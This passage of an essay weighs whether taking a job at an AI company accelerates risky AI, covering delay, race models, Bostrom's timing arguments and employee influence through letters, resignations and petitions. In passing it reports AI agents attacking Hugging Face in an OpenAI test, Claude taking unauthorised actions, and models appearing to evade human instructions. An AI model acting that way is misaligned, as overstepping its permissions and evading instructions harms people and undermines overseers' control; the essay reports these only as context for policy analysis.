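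An engineer who directs a hundred AI agents contributes only the difference between what the agents achieve and what they would have achieved under a colleague. The company would otherwise have given the chips that run the agents to somebody else, so the engineer can't be credited with all of the agents' work. The difference could still be large if good judgement is rare.

A worker who improves one model could also speed up later ones, because a better model helps to build the next. Cunningham and colleagues measure models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that AI progress would keep accelerating by itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by 9% since coding agents appeared, though they think the figure has been rising.

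At 9%, the feedback is about 60% of the way to the 15% threshold. An initial gain would then lead to a further 0.6 times as much, then 0.36 times, and so on, for a total of 2.5 times the original. On this very rough reasoning, three hours could become about seven, provided there was time for several generations of models. The three-hour formula also ignores that ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones, which would lower the estimate. If the feedback passes the 15% threshold, the total would keep growing until something else, such as a shortage of chips, limited it.

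### Ideas, publicity and money

A worker can also speed up AI at other companies if their discoveries are published rather than kept secret. For this reason, one expert in the 80,000 Hours survey objected to publishing advances, releasing models and even drawing attention to the technique behind a result. Another warned that companies that promise to become secretive when it matters will by then have published enough for others to follow them, partly to attract researchers who want to publish.

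How much a leak matters depends on what others can do with it. A third expert thought that a method might make less difference if it was designed for today's hardware or was very similar to what other teams were already doing. Ideas can also spread without publication, since people change jobs and competitors can learn what is possible from a successful product.

ChatGPT is the best-known example of the effect of publicity. Christiano defended his work on human feedback in the post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. One commenter on the post guessed that ChatGPT had increased investment in AI by about $10 billion and gave most of the credit to human feedback. Others thought people were mainly impressed that the chatbot was free and easy to use.

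A second commenter guessed that, without ChatGPT's release, artificial general intelligence would have arrived one to four weeks later. In the three-hour example, it would take about 60 to 230 average researchers to have the same effect. These are informal guesses from early 2023, before anyone could see much of what followed. But they suggest that someone who helps launch a hugely popular product could easily accelerate AI more than someone who spends years making small improvements to models.

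The same commenter used the first commenter's estimate to put total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, and guessed that an extra $10 billion in one year would speed up AI by less than a week. If so, a fundraiser would have had to bring in at least $170 million to match the researcher's three hours. The first commenter thought that the money ChatGPT attracted would speed up AI three to five times as much as other AI investment, because more of it would go towards general intelligence. That would reduce the sum to between $35 million and $60 million. Only money that would not otherwise have gone to AI counts, since taking an investor from a rival adds nothing to the total.

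The engineer would also speed up AI somewhat by taking the safety job. Christiano argued that safety research usually accounts for only a small part of progress in capabilities, because few people do it and they are not trying to speed AI up. If a safety researcher contributes a tenth as much to capabilities as an average colleague on the training team, the acceleration falls from three hours to 17 minutes.

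## Whether faster development makes a catastrophe more likely

A worker who brings transformative AI forward by three hours adds to the risk only if people would have used those hours to make it safer. 80,000 Hours calls the argument that they would "very powerful". Researchers need time to learn how to control more capable models, governments to pass laws, and the public to understand what the companies are building.

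Losing time to faster development can do more harm at some stages than at others. Legislators lose as much from an hour cut at one stage as at another, because a law takes about as long to pass whether models improve quickly or slowly. But alignment researchers may learn little until they have a model capable enough to misbehave in the ways they fear. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that this is why slowing AI down made little sense in 2023. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people significantly, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He thinks researchers can learn far more from today's models.

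If Amodei is right, speeding up AI now does more harm than speeding it up in 2023 did, because researchers had little to study then. This view is convenient for Amodei, whose company was building frontier models in 2023. It also leaves out how extra time could have helped people pass laws, negotiate treaties and train new researchers.

### What a year of delay might be worth

Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used it to work on alignment. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that making the risk very small would take "many years of slowdown". In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help. The two views are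 compatible, because the first two years could remove a lot of risk and still leave far too much. Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty with no end date, although Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually.

Comparing these views with the effect of one worker requires percentages, and the ones used here are invented. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 25% and two extra years would halve it. Each extra year then lowers the risk by about six percentage points, and three extra hours lower it by about 21 in a million. If it would take ten extra years to lower the risk from 25% to 1%, three hours lower it by about eight in a million. If a year lowers the risk by only 0.1 percentage points, perhaps because nobody uses the time well, three hours lower it by about one in three million. The first result is about 60 times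 the last.

Forecasts of the risk from AI arriving at different dates are an unreliable guide to the value of delay. Someone might put the risk at 60% if AI arrives before 2030 and 55% if it arrives in the following decade, a drop of about half a point a year. Some of that drop may be there because AI that arrives later is more likely to have come by a different technical route, or after governments had agreed on strict rules. Delaying the AI we would otherwise get in 2028 might do much more or much less good than that.

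Slowing one activity also delays advanced AI by less than one might expect. Lifland's group modelled a rule that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for AI research. In the median result, the rule delayed full automation of that research by about two months. Holding back a pretraining run for six weeks while other research continued delayed dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, an estimate Lifland thinks is slightly low.

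### Hardware overhang

Delay could even be harmful if it holds back only one of the inputs to AI progress. A hardware overhang builds up when chips accumulate faster than developers use them to train more capable models. When development resumes, capabilities can make a large jump, and people have less time to study the stages in between.

The computing power used in training has grown four- or fivefold a year. If frontier companies' stock of chips kept growing that fast during a halt, the first training run after a one-year halt could be four or five times as large as the last one before it, and after a two-year halt 16 to 25 times as large. Bostrom points out that better algorithms could accumulate in the same way. In an extreme case, a pause might last until people could run dangerous models on ordinary consumer hardware, which no government could control.

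How serious an overhang is depends on what keeps growing during the delay. Chip makers build for their customers, so a long slowdown that reduced demand would also reduce the stockpile of chips. Turning down a job at a chip maker helps slow the growth in chips, while turning down a job improving algorithms does not, so the overhang argument is a poor defence of working on chips.

The argument also depends on the date. 80,000 Hours worried in 2024 that slowing AI development at that time could make progress faster later, when developers would be much closer to transformative AI. If AI has now begun to speed up its own development, that later period may have started. If so, anyone who accepts the argument should want slower progress now, provided the slowdown doesn't end suddenly.

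### A careful company's lead

80,000 Hours also accepts that an unusually responsible company could reduce the risk by moving faster, if it kept less cautious projects out of the lead. Suppose a careful company would finish a dangerous model in 24 months and its rival in 27, which leaves three months for extra testing. A new employee helps the careful company finish in 23 months. If it spends the extra month on testing, it can release a safer model on the same day as before. But if the rival responds by finishing a month earlier too, the lead is still three months and everyone else has one month less to prepare.

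In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), like Karnofsky, thinks a careful company pushes its competitors towards better practices. He thinks it has more influence when it leads, but acknowledges that being ahead "also accelerates the field". To increase that influence, he asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says this almost always works once a few recruits have done it.

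He adds in a footnote that this works to some extent even for a company that isn't in the lead. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, uses that concession against him, arguing that Anthropic's example makes others race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, which is a bad trade-off if even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate". A defender of the strategy would need to show that the company uses its lead to work on safety and that its rivals don't just speed up to match it.

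### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition affects safety when several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

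Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. Here *e* is the enmity between the teams, which ranges from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster). Each team's skill is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. When *μ* is high, skill mostly decides the race and a team gains little by cutting precautions.

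Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its own level of safety alone. If there are *n* teams and none of them knows any team's skill, even its own, the chance of disaster is

1 − *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

or zero if *μ* is at least *e* × *n*. More teams and greater enmity both increase the danger. A team that cuts its precautions pays for it only if it would have won anyway, and with more teams in the race that happens less often.

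If every team knows every other team's skill, the most skilled team wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the second. With a lead of *Δ*, it chooses a safety level of *Δ*/*e*, or 1 if that is lower. At maximum enmity, a team with a lead of 0.3 has a 70% chance of causing a disaster, and a lead of 0.4 reduces this to 60%. The formulas give the following chances of disaster when *μ* is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
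|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In every row, disaster is least likely when teams know no one's skill, including their own. But when enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's skill than only their own. Adding teams can also reduce the danger if each knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal. With *μ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

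The table is relevant to OpenAI's decision to publish its perplexity losses, which Zarkesh welcomed as an olive branch. For two teams at maximum enmity, going from complete ignorance to full knowledge raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%. If the openness also built enough trust to halve the enmity, the chance would instead fall to 42%. Such disclosures may therefore be valuable if they help rivals trust each other, but dangerous if they only show how close the race is.

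These percentages are not forecasts, since nobody can measure enmity or skill on such a scale. The model has no dates, so it cannot show whether an extra month of safety research helps. It also leaves out regulators and the chance for teams to learn from smaller accidents. It assumes that every team understands the danger and wants to avoid it, whereas Karnofsky thinks some real developers don't believe in it. Those developers would probably take fewer precautions than the formulas predict.

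The model shows how two jobs that speed up AI by the same amount could have opposite effects on the race. If companies know roughly where they stand, a job at the leading company widens the gap and allows more caution, while the same job at the company in second place narrows the gap.

### Releasing models early

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) argues that people adapt better to powerful AI if it arrives gradually. They can try weaker systems, discover the problems and pass laws while the stakes are low. OpenAI hoped to avoid having only "one shot to get it right".

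People do learn from weaker systems. The attack on Hugging Face is one of the two reasons Amodei gives for wanting to slow down, and it did little damage compared with what he thinks a more capable swarm of agents could do. However, the agents that carried it out were in a test at OpenAI, so the warning didn't depend on releasing them to the public.

The argument supports small steps between models more than an early date. If a company releases every model promptly but trains new ones twice as fast, the public has half as long to get used to each. Elon Musk has suggested that research is unlikely to slow down but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That might limit misuse, but outsiders would know less about the most advanced models as development continued.

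An engineer who helps customers use an existing model may teach people something about AI, whereas one who makes the next training run more efficient mostly brings the next model sooner.

### What delay costs people alive today

Bostrom argues that these discussions often overlook the people who die while the world waits for superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He therefore compares the decision to build it to that of a patient with severe heart disease considering a dangerous operation, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

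He assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence reduced everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the chance that launching it kills everyone. Launching it now then gives people alive today more expected years than never launching it if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true as long as *x* is below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If life expectancy rose by only 20 years, to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be about 33%.

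Few people have to choose between launching now and never launching, so Bostrom also works out how long to wait if safety research steadily reduces the risk. The best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and research is slow. A short wait is enough if research is very fast, and waiting achieves little if it is very slow, so the best delay is longest between these extremes.

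In Bostrom's basic model, one person in 40, or 2.5%, dies in each year of waiting. If the risk of a launch is 20%, another year is worth it if it reduces that risk by more than about two percentage points (80% of 2.5%). But the model overstates deaths in the first few years because it uses a constant death rate, while real people mostly die when they are old. The actual rate of 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75% of the world's population a year, so a year's delay would need to reduce the risk by only about 0.6 points. If Amodei's extra year or two would "greatly reduce" the risk, the delay should easily be worth it.

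Bostrom's conclusions are also more favourable to a pause than one might infer from the 97% figure. He expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the dangerous system itself, with very rapid progress for weeks or months and fast progress for perhaps another year. In many versions of his model, the best strategy is therefore what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the system quickly and then pausing before launching it fully.

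This is a weak reason to take a capabilities job, because an employee who speeds up the first stage cannot make anyone pause at the second. The leaders of a company with a close rival may feel unable to wait. Bostrom admits that nobody has full control over the timing, and he does not present his results as policy advice. He also warns that a badly designed pause could push research into military or secret projects, or become permanent. Those objections apply to some ways of slowing AI down, but hardly to an engineer turning down a job.

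Waiting also leaves people exposed to other dangers, such as war and engineered pandemics, which advanced AI might help to prevent. Bostrom cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, who used a 2020 model to argue that faster economic growth could shorten a period when humanity can build doomsday technologies but isn't yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety. Applying this to AI would mean comparing the yearly risk from everything else with how much a year of research reduces the risk from AI. If the other dangers carried a 0.1% risk each year (an invented figure), a one-year delay that removed a percentage point of AI risk would still be well worth it.

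The most common objection to Bostrom's paper is that it counts only people who are already alive. In the LessWrong discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he replied that he would not argue that this view is correct or that he would endorse it all things considered. Counting future generations greatly changes the result. If humanity could otherwise last another million years, a one-year delay loses about a millionth of that future, so it is worth accepting if it reduces the risk of extinction by more than one in a million. Bostrom showed in 2003 that this reasoning could justify very long delays.

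Some critics also object on behalf of people alive today. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström, who is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65, calls the case for speeding up AI "abhorrent" in the present circumstances.

### The order in which technologies arrive

Differential technological development, an idea Bostrom introduced in the early 2000s, means speeding up protective technologies relative to the dangerous ones they protect against. For example, a reliable way to detect deception in AI models would be far more useful a year before the first model that could deceive its makers than a year after.

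This gives safety researchers a better measure of their work than the date alone. Suppose that one of them brings transformative AI forward by 17 minutes, as in the earlier example, but also brings a working deception detector forward by a day. The detector then arrives nearly a day earlier relative to transformative AI. Someone whose work brings both forward by a day leaves the time between them unchanged and gives legislators a day less before transformative AI arrives.

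Armstrong and colleagues similarly proposed directing AI research towards designs with which a team gains little by taking risks, which would mean a higher *μ* in their model. They thought people had only limited influence over *μ*, because it depends mostly on the technology.

Better protection can also encourage people to take more risks. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more. Spreading safety techniques might lead a reckless developer to launch sooner. A technique is less likely to have this effect if it also shows how dangerous a model still is.

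### Where company leaders stood in late 2026

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on limits to how capable their models could become, and not cross them until researchers had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He warned that AI could accelerate its own development as soon as 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Altman endorsed the proposal. Eight days later, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay that also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI, as The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reported.

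Amodei wrote on the same day that developers needed to slow down at "this most treacherous stretch of the journey". But he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. Lifland would instead pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible.

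AI company leaders' calls for a slower pace are some evidence that faster development adds to the risk at this stage, because these leaders know their own models well and usually profit from moving faster. The evidence would be stronger if they had given up more by slowing down. A shared limit could also protect the leading companies from competitors, and talk of caution may reassure politicians. In early November, The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic had continued to release advanced models after their leaders called for a slower pace.

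## Whether employees change what their companies do

Many people who join AI companies hope for inside influence, meaning an effect on the company's decisions beyond their assigned work. People who dislike what an organisation is doing can protest from within or leave, which the economist Albert Hirschman called *voice* and *exit* in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970).

Exit and voice affect each other. Managers pay more attention to a protester who might leave, but the people who care most are often the first to go, which ends the protests. Hirschman also noticed that leaving doesn't protect anyone from an organisation that can harm the whole world, so a member may feel less able to leave as the organisation gets worse. He thought people usually reasoned this way to excuse opportunism, but reluctantly admitted that they might be right if the organisation could cause a great enough disaster.

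Companies sometimes change course after their staff protest, but the real cause may be an accident, a new law or a rival's decision. The timing of events and the reasons executives give can help identify the cause, though rarely with certainty.

### OpenAI's staff threaten to leave

The clearest display of employee power at an AI company did not make that company more cautious. On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Five days after his dismissal, OpenAI announced his return, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

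Investors also wanted Altman back, and many employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. But the employees' threat to leave was powerful by itself, because OpenAI would have been worth little without them. The board had explained so little that few employees can have thought they were taking a side on AI safety. Staff who wanted a slowdown could make the same threat if nearly everyone joined them.

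A small group of safety researchers had much less power. In July 2023 OpenAI created a "superalignment" team to work out how to control superintelligence, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. Former staff later told reporters that the team never received its share and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for more. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* recalls Leike's remark that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

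Few safety researchers will be as well placed as those two. Sutskever was a co-founder and the chief scientist, and had sat on the board until the crisis. They could also point to a public promise, but it was weak. OpenAI had promised the computing power over four years, so nobody could prove after ten months that it had broken its word.

### Anthropic's scaling policy

The best example of a careful company influencing its rivals is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Published in September 2023, it was the first policy of its kind and set out which safeguards Anthropic would need before training or releasing more dangerous models. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. They add that the frameworks became a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European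 Union.

Anthropic's staff deserve only part of the credit for safety frameworks. The evaluators who later became METR helped develop the idea. The British government asked companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and 16 companies promised safety frameworks at the next summit, in Seoul. Still, it is easier for a government to ask for something that one company has already done. Anthropic's staff wrote a working example, which people outside the company used to put pressure on other companies.

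Anthropic's safety policy proved easy to change. The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter levels for more dangerous models, and in 2023 Anthropic promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had still not defined level 4 as fully as it had promised. Anthropic replied that the 2023 version was out of date and that in October 2024 it had changed how the levels worked.

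Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place from version 3.0 of the policy. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reported. Anthropic also moved some of its most demanding security standards, which would protect models from theft by foreign governments, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

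In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments by changing the policy. Williams and Freund are less critical. The old policy had a clause that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to build equally dangerous models without such safeguards, and Williams and Freund had doubted that the company would ever pause. They fault Anthropic for letting people believe that its promise to pause was binding. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

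In return, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it would explain why it had gone ahead with its models, including some that it uses only internally. Williams and Freund value these reports, and their opinion of the new policy improved as they studied it. But they note that California and the EU already appear to expect companies to provide much of this information. Some of the new openness may therefore be due more to legislators than to anyone at Anthropic. The company also still largely judges its own risks, and it acknowledges in the new policy that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment.

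Employees did influence this decision, because Karnofsky led the work on the new version. He has feared an AI catastrophe for many years, and he used his position to remove the company's strongest promise because he thought it was doing harm. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had become more dangerous could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had a motive not to admit it. Karnofsky would presumably call the revision a success, but someone who had joined Anthropic to defend the pause commitment would not. People who want AI companies to have more worried employees should expect those employees to disagree about what to do.

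### The employee letter and the summer pauses

In late July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, employees of several frontier companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which soon had more than 1,200 signatures. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research.

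The signatories wanted the government to prepare the means to slow AI down later, as thezvi pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. People could therefore sign even if they thought it was too early to act. Danny Sawyer, a signatory from Google, thought that deliberately controlling the pace might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. News coverage made the request sound bolder than it was, with Gold (2026) reporting in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that the signatories wanted the government to slow AI down.

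OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours, according to Fortune (2026). This is weaker evidence of employee influence than it seems, because Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist had both signed it. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that two non-profits also helped to organise it. The companies gave up nothing by endorsing the letter, since it was addressed to the government.

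Three weeks later, OpenAI paused some work on its models, and Anthropic soon did the same. Some people in the industry credited the letter. Roon, a commentator on X who is widely believed to work at OpenAI, asked whether the pauses were a "success story" for the letter, but hoped companies would act next time before something went wrong.

The companies gave other reasons. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) linked OpenAI's pause to its discovery that its next model, Astra, might pose critical cybersecurity risks. Altman told Heath (2026), in *Will Anthropic slow down?*, that OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run was on hold while the company studied "various degrees of misalignment".

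Anthropic's behaviour that summer is a rough test of the letter's influence. The company endorsed the letter in July, but in mid-August it still insisted that its safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. At the end of August it announced that it had paused some training after Claude took unauthorised actions. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Several weeks passed between the endorsement and the announcement, which suggests that the letter wasn't enough to make Anthropic pause and that the incidents mattered more.

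The letter may still have affected how the companies responded to those incidents. Executives who have just said publicly that they might need to slow down will find it awkward to carry on as usual after an alarming discovery, and their staff can remind them of what they signed. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much the letter mattered in August.

The government has done less than the signatories asked. By the end of November, Amodei had welcomed a US-China hotline for reporting AI incidents but was still asking Congress for a law to control the pace of development.

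### A delayed training run

Zarkesh wrote that Anthropic had delayed its next big pretraining run, and the company has confirmed this. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had put the run off by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. He said that no incident had prompted the delay.

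In its share prospectus of October 26, Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. A company can get into legal trouble for a false statement in a prospectus, so the prospectus is better evidence than an essay. But Tech Trenches points out that outsiders never saw the original schedule and that Anthropic alone decides when it is ready to resume.

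Amodei didn't say whether employees had asked for the delay. Some may have. The Straits Times reported that staff at several AI companies were urging executives to pause development after Coxon's resignation. There was also pressure from outside the companies. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story carried by WPXI, mentions watchdogs and a series of cases in which models seemed to evade human instructions. Anthropic was also selling shares to the public for the first time, which gave it a reason to look responsible. The delay doesn't seem to have frightened investors. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's announcement, although index funds had to buy them that day regardless.

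Even if employees had caused the delay, each would be responsible for only a small part of it. By the estimate in the previous section, holding back a pretraining run for six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by two or three days. If pressure from 1,000 employees raised the chance of such a delay by ten percentage points (both numbers are invented), together they would gain six hours in expectation, or about 22 seconds each. In the earlier example, an average capabilities researcher brought transformative AI forward by about 40 minutes for each year of work. To make up for this through inside influence, a capabilities researcher would need to do far more than add their name to a list.

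A senior adviser acting alone might raise the chance of the same delay by one percentage point. That would gain an expected 36 minutes, nearly enough to cancel out a year of average capabilities work. The comparison also leaves out what the company does with the time. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, having already moved dozens, and had fixed over 18,000 security problems. That work could be worth much more than a few days of delay.

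### Letting evaluators in

Anthropic's decision to admit outside evaluators may matter more than the delay, because they can check some of what the company says about itself. Amodei promised in September to give them access like an employee's. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported that the company had begun giving this access to a team from METR. Six METR staff received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish their findings without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions.

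thezvi calls it an excellent promise but thinks that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, which made the same one, has fully kept it. Companies have trade secrets to protect, and full access is expensive and inconvenient for them.

It is hard to say how much employees contributed to this. METR had already spent a year reviewing Anthropic's Risk Reports, and researchers outside the companies had long complained about restrictions on what evaluators could publish. Amodei made the promise four days after Coxon resigned, but the two reasons he gave for wanting to slow down were the attack on Hugging Face and AI's growing ability to build its successors.

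The arrangement also changes the engineer's choice between the safety team and the evaluator. The main advantage of the company job was access to unreleased models and the people who build them. If an evaluator's staff can have much of that access and still publish what they find, the company job has less of an advantage. But only six people have this access so far, and Anthropic could revoke it.

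### A petition at Google

Alex Turner worked on alignment at Google DeepMind for more than two years. When Google was considering a contract with the Pentagon, he got more than 250 employees to support a petition and sent the leadership a 25-page alternative proposal, according to reports cited by NDTV. Google signed a deal that, in Turner's view, put no binding limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. He announced his resignation in July 2026. Google says it still opposes domestic mass surveillance, and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Turner replies that nothing binds the company to that position.

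Google's staff had won a similar dispute in 2018. Thousands of them signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons. It withdrew that promise in February 2025.

Turner had far fewer signatures, and he was asking Google to restore limits it had recently removed, less than seven years after the 2018 victory. Other AI companies were also working for the Pentagon by then, which made it easier for Google's leaders to argue that refusing would achieve nothing. The dispute was mostly about the military use of AI rather than catastrophe, but it suggests that a careful, detailed proposal from respected staff may have little influence when the leadership wants a contract.

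### What resignations achieved

The resignations of the seven people who left OpenAI to found Anthropic were probably the most consequential in the industry's history. According to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*, they wanted to build a company that put safety first. That company became one of OpenAI's strongest competitors, and Zarkesh and Karnofsky disagree about whether founding it did more good than harm.

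The people who left OpenAI in 2024 had a more modest effect. Leike, a leading safety researcher, moved to another frontier company, Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo chose to speak out, though staying silent would have been more comfortable, and became a well-known forecaster of AI risk. After a public outcry, OpenAI released former staff from agreements that had stopped them criticising it. In June, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter warning of the dangers of advanced AI (Burga, 2024, *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public*). They wanted protection for employees who speak out, and the following year California passed a law giving whistleblowers at frontier companies some protection.

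These gains mostly made it easier for the next person to complain, and did not obviously make OpenAI more careful. David Robinson, who led safety work there, resigned in 2026 and wrote in The Atlantic that the company's culture was "broken". In an NPR interview (*Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, WBOI), he said that OpenAI had grown by trying things out, which worked well for chatbots but not for agents that act in the world. He wanted it to run more like an airport or a nuclear power station, where one tired person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. OpenAI answered that it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, but it did not announce any change in response.

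Coxon's resignation had a faster and more visible effect. Researchers at several companies began to say openly what they had been saying in private. "Jacob took the group chat public," one Anthropic employee wrote to colleagues, according to The Straits Times. The day after he resigned, Anthropic said it wanted a lawful way for companies to jointly control the pace of releases, and OpenAI said it would slow or stop work on systems it could not properly safeguard. Altman told his staff around then that he was willing to slow down alongside rivals. Members of Congress called for investigations, and Representative Ro Khanna proposed a new agency to regulate AI.

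Much of this would probably have happened eventually. The attack on Hugging Face had already alarmed the same researchers, and both companies had endorsed the employee letter. But Coxon's post made it harder for executives and politicians to wait. Unlike concerns raised internally, it also reached an audience that the company does not control. So far, the response has included more statements than binding rules.

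Other insiders have given testimony on frominside.ai. A collection like this can show that others share one person's complaint, which makes the complaint harder for a company to dismiss. The collection may matter most as evidence for legislators, since a chief executive already knows, or could find out, what the staff think.

Resignations and pressure from inside the company have worked best together. Coxon's departure strengthened the position of colleagues still at Anthropic, who could ask its leaders for a pause. They might have had less success without his resignation, which would have mattered less if everyone who agreed with him had already left.

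### The scientists who built the atomic bomb

Some scientists on the Manhattan Project faced a similar choice. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, joined because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. When he learned in late 1944 that the Germans had given up, he left Los Alamos. He is usually described as the only scientist to leave the project for reasons of conscience. He agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, and the work continued without him.

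Others protested from inside. In June 1945, a committee of scientists in Chicago led by James Franck urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place before using it on Japan, and warned of an arms race. The government's four scientific advisers, including Robert Oppenheimer, replied that they saw no acceptable alternative to military use. In July, Leo Szilard, who had helped persuade President Roosevelt to take up atomic research in 1939, collected 70 signatures on a petition to President Truman. Officials held it up, and Truman probably did not see it before the bombing of Hiroshima.

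The scientists had more success in public. After the war, they campaigned for civilian control of atomic energy, which Congress approved in 1946. In 1957, Rotblat helped to found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control. He and the conferences shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

AI employees have some advantages over these scientists, since they can publish their objections and threaten to join a competitor. But they may have less time. It took Rotblat 13 years to help start Pugwash, far longer than Rodriguez thinks humanity may have before a point of no return on AI. Szilard's experience is also a warning to people who join a dangerous project early hoping to guide it, because by 1945 he had almost no say in how the government used the bomb.

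### Successes nobody hears about

This record leaves out most of what happens inside AI companies. If a safety researcher persuades a manager to fix a dangerous flaw before a launch, the company has no reason to announce that it nearly released a dangerous model, and the researcher may have a duty of confidentiality. If the manager refuses and the researcher resigns in protest, newspapers may report it. The public therefore hears more often about employees who failed to change a decision than about those who succeeded, and employees may have more influence than the cases above suggest.

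An employee who raises a concern, loses the argument and goes back to work also leaves no public record. There may be many more of these employees than researchers who succeed, so the unreported cases are not necessarily encouraging.

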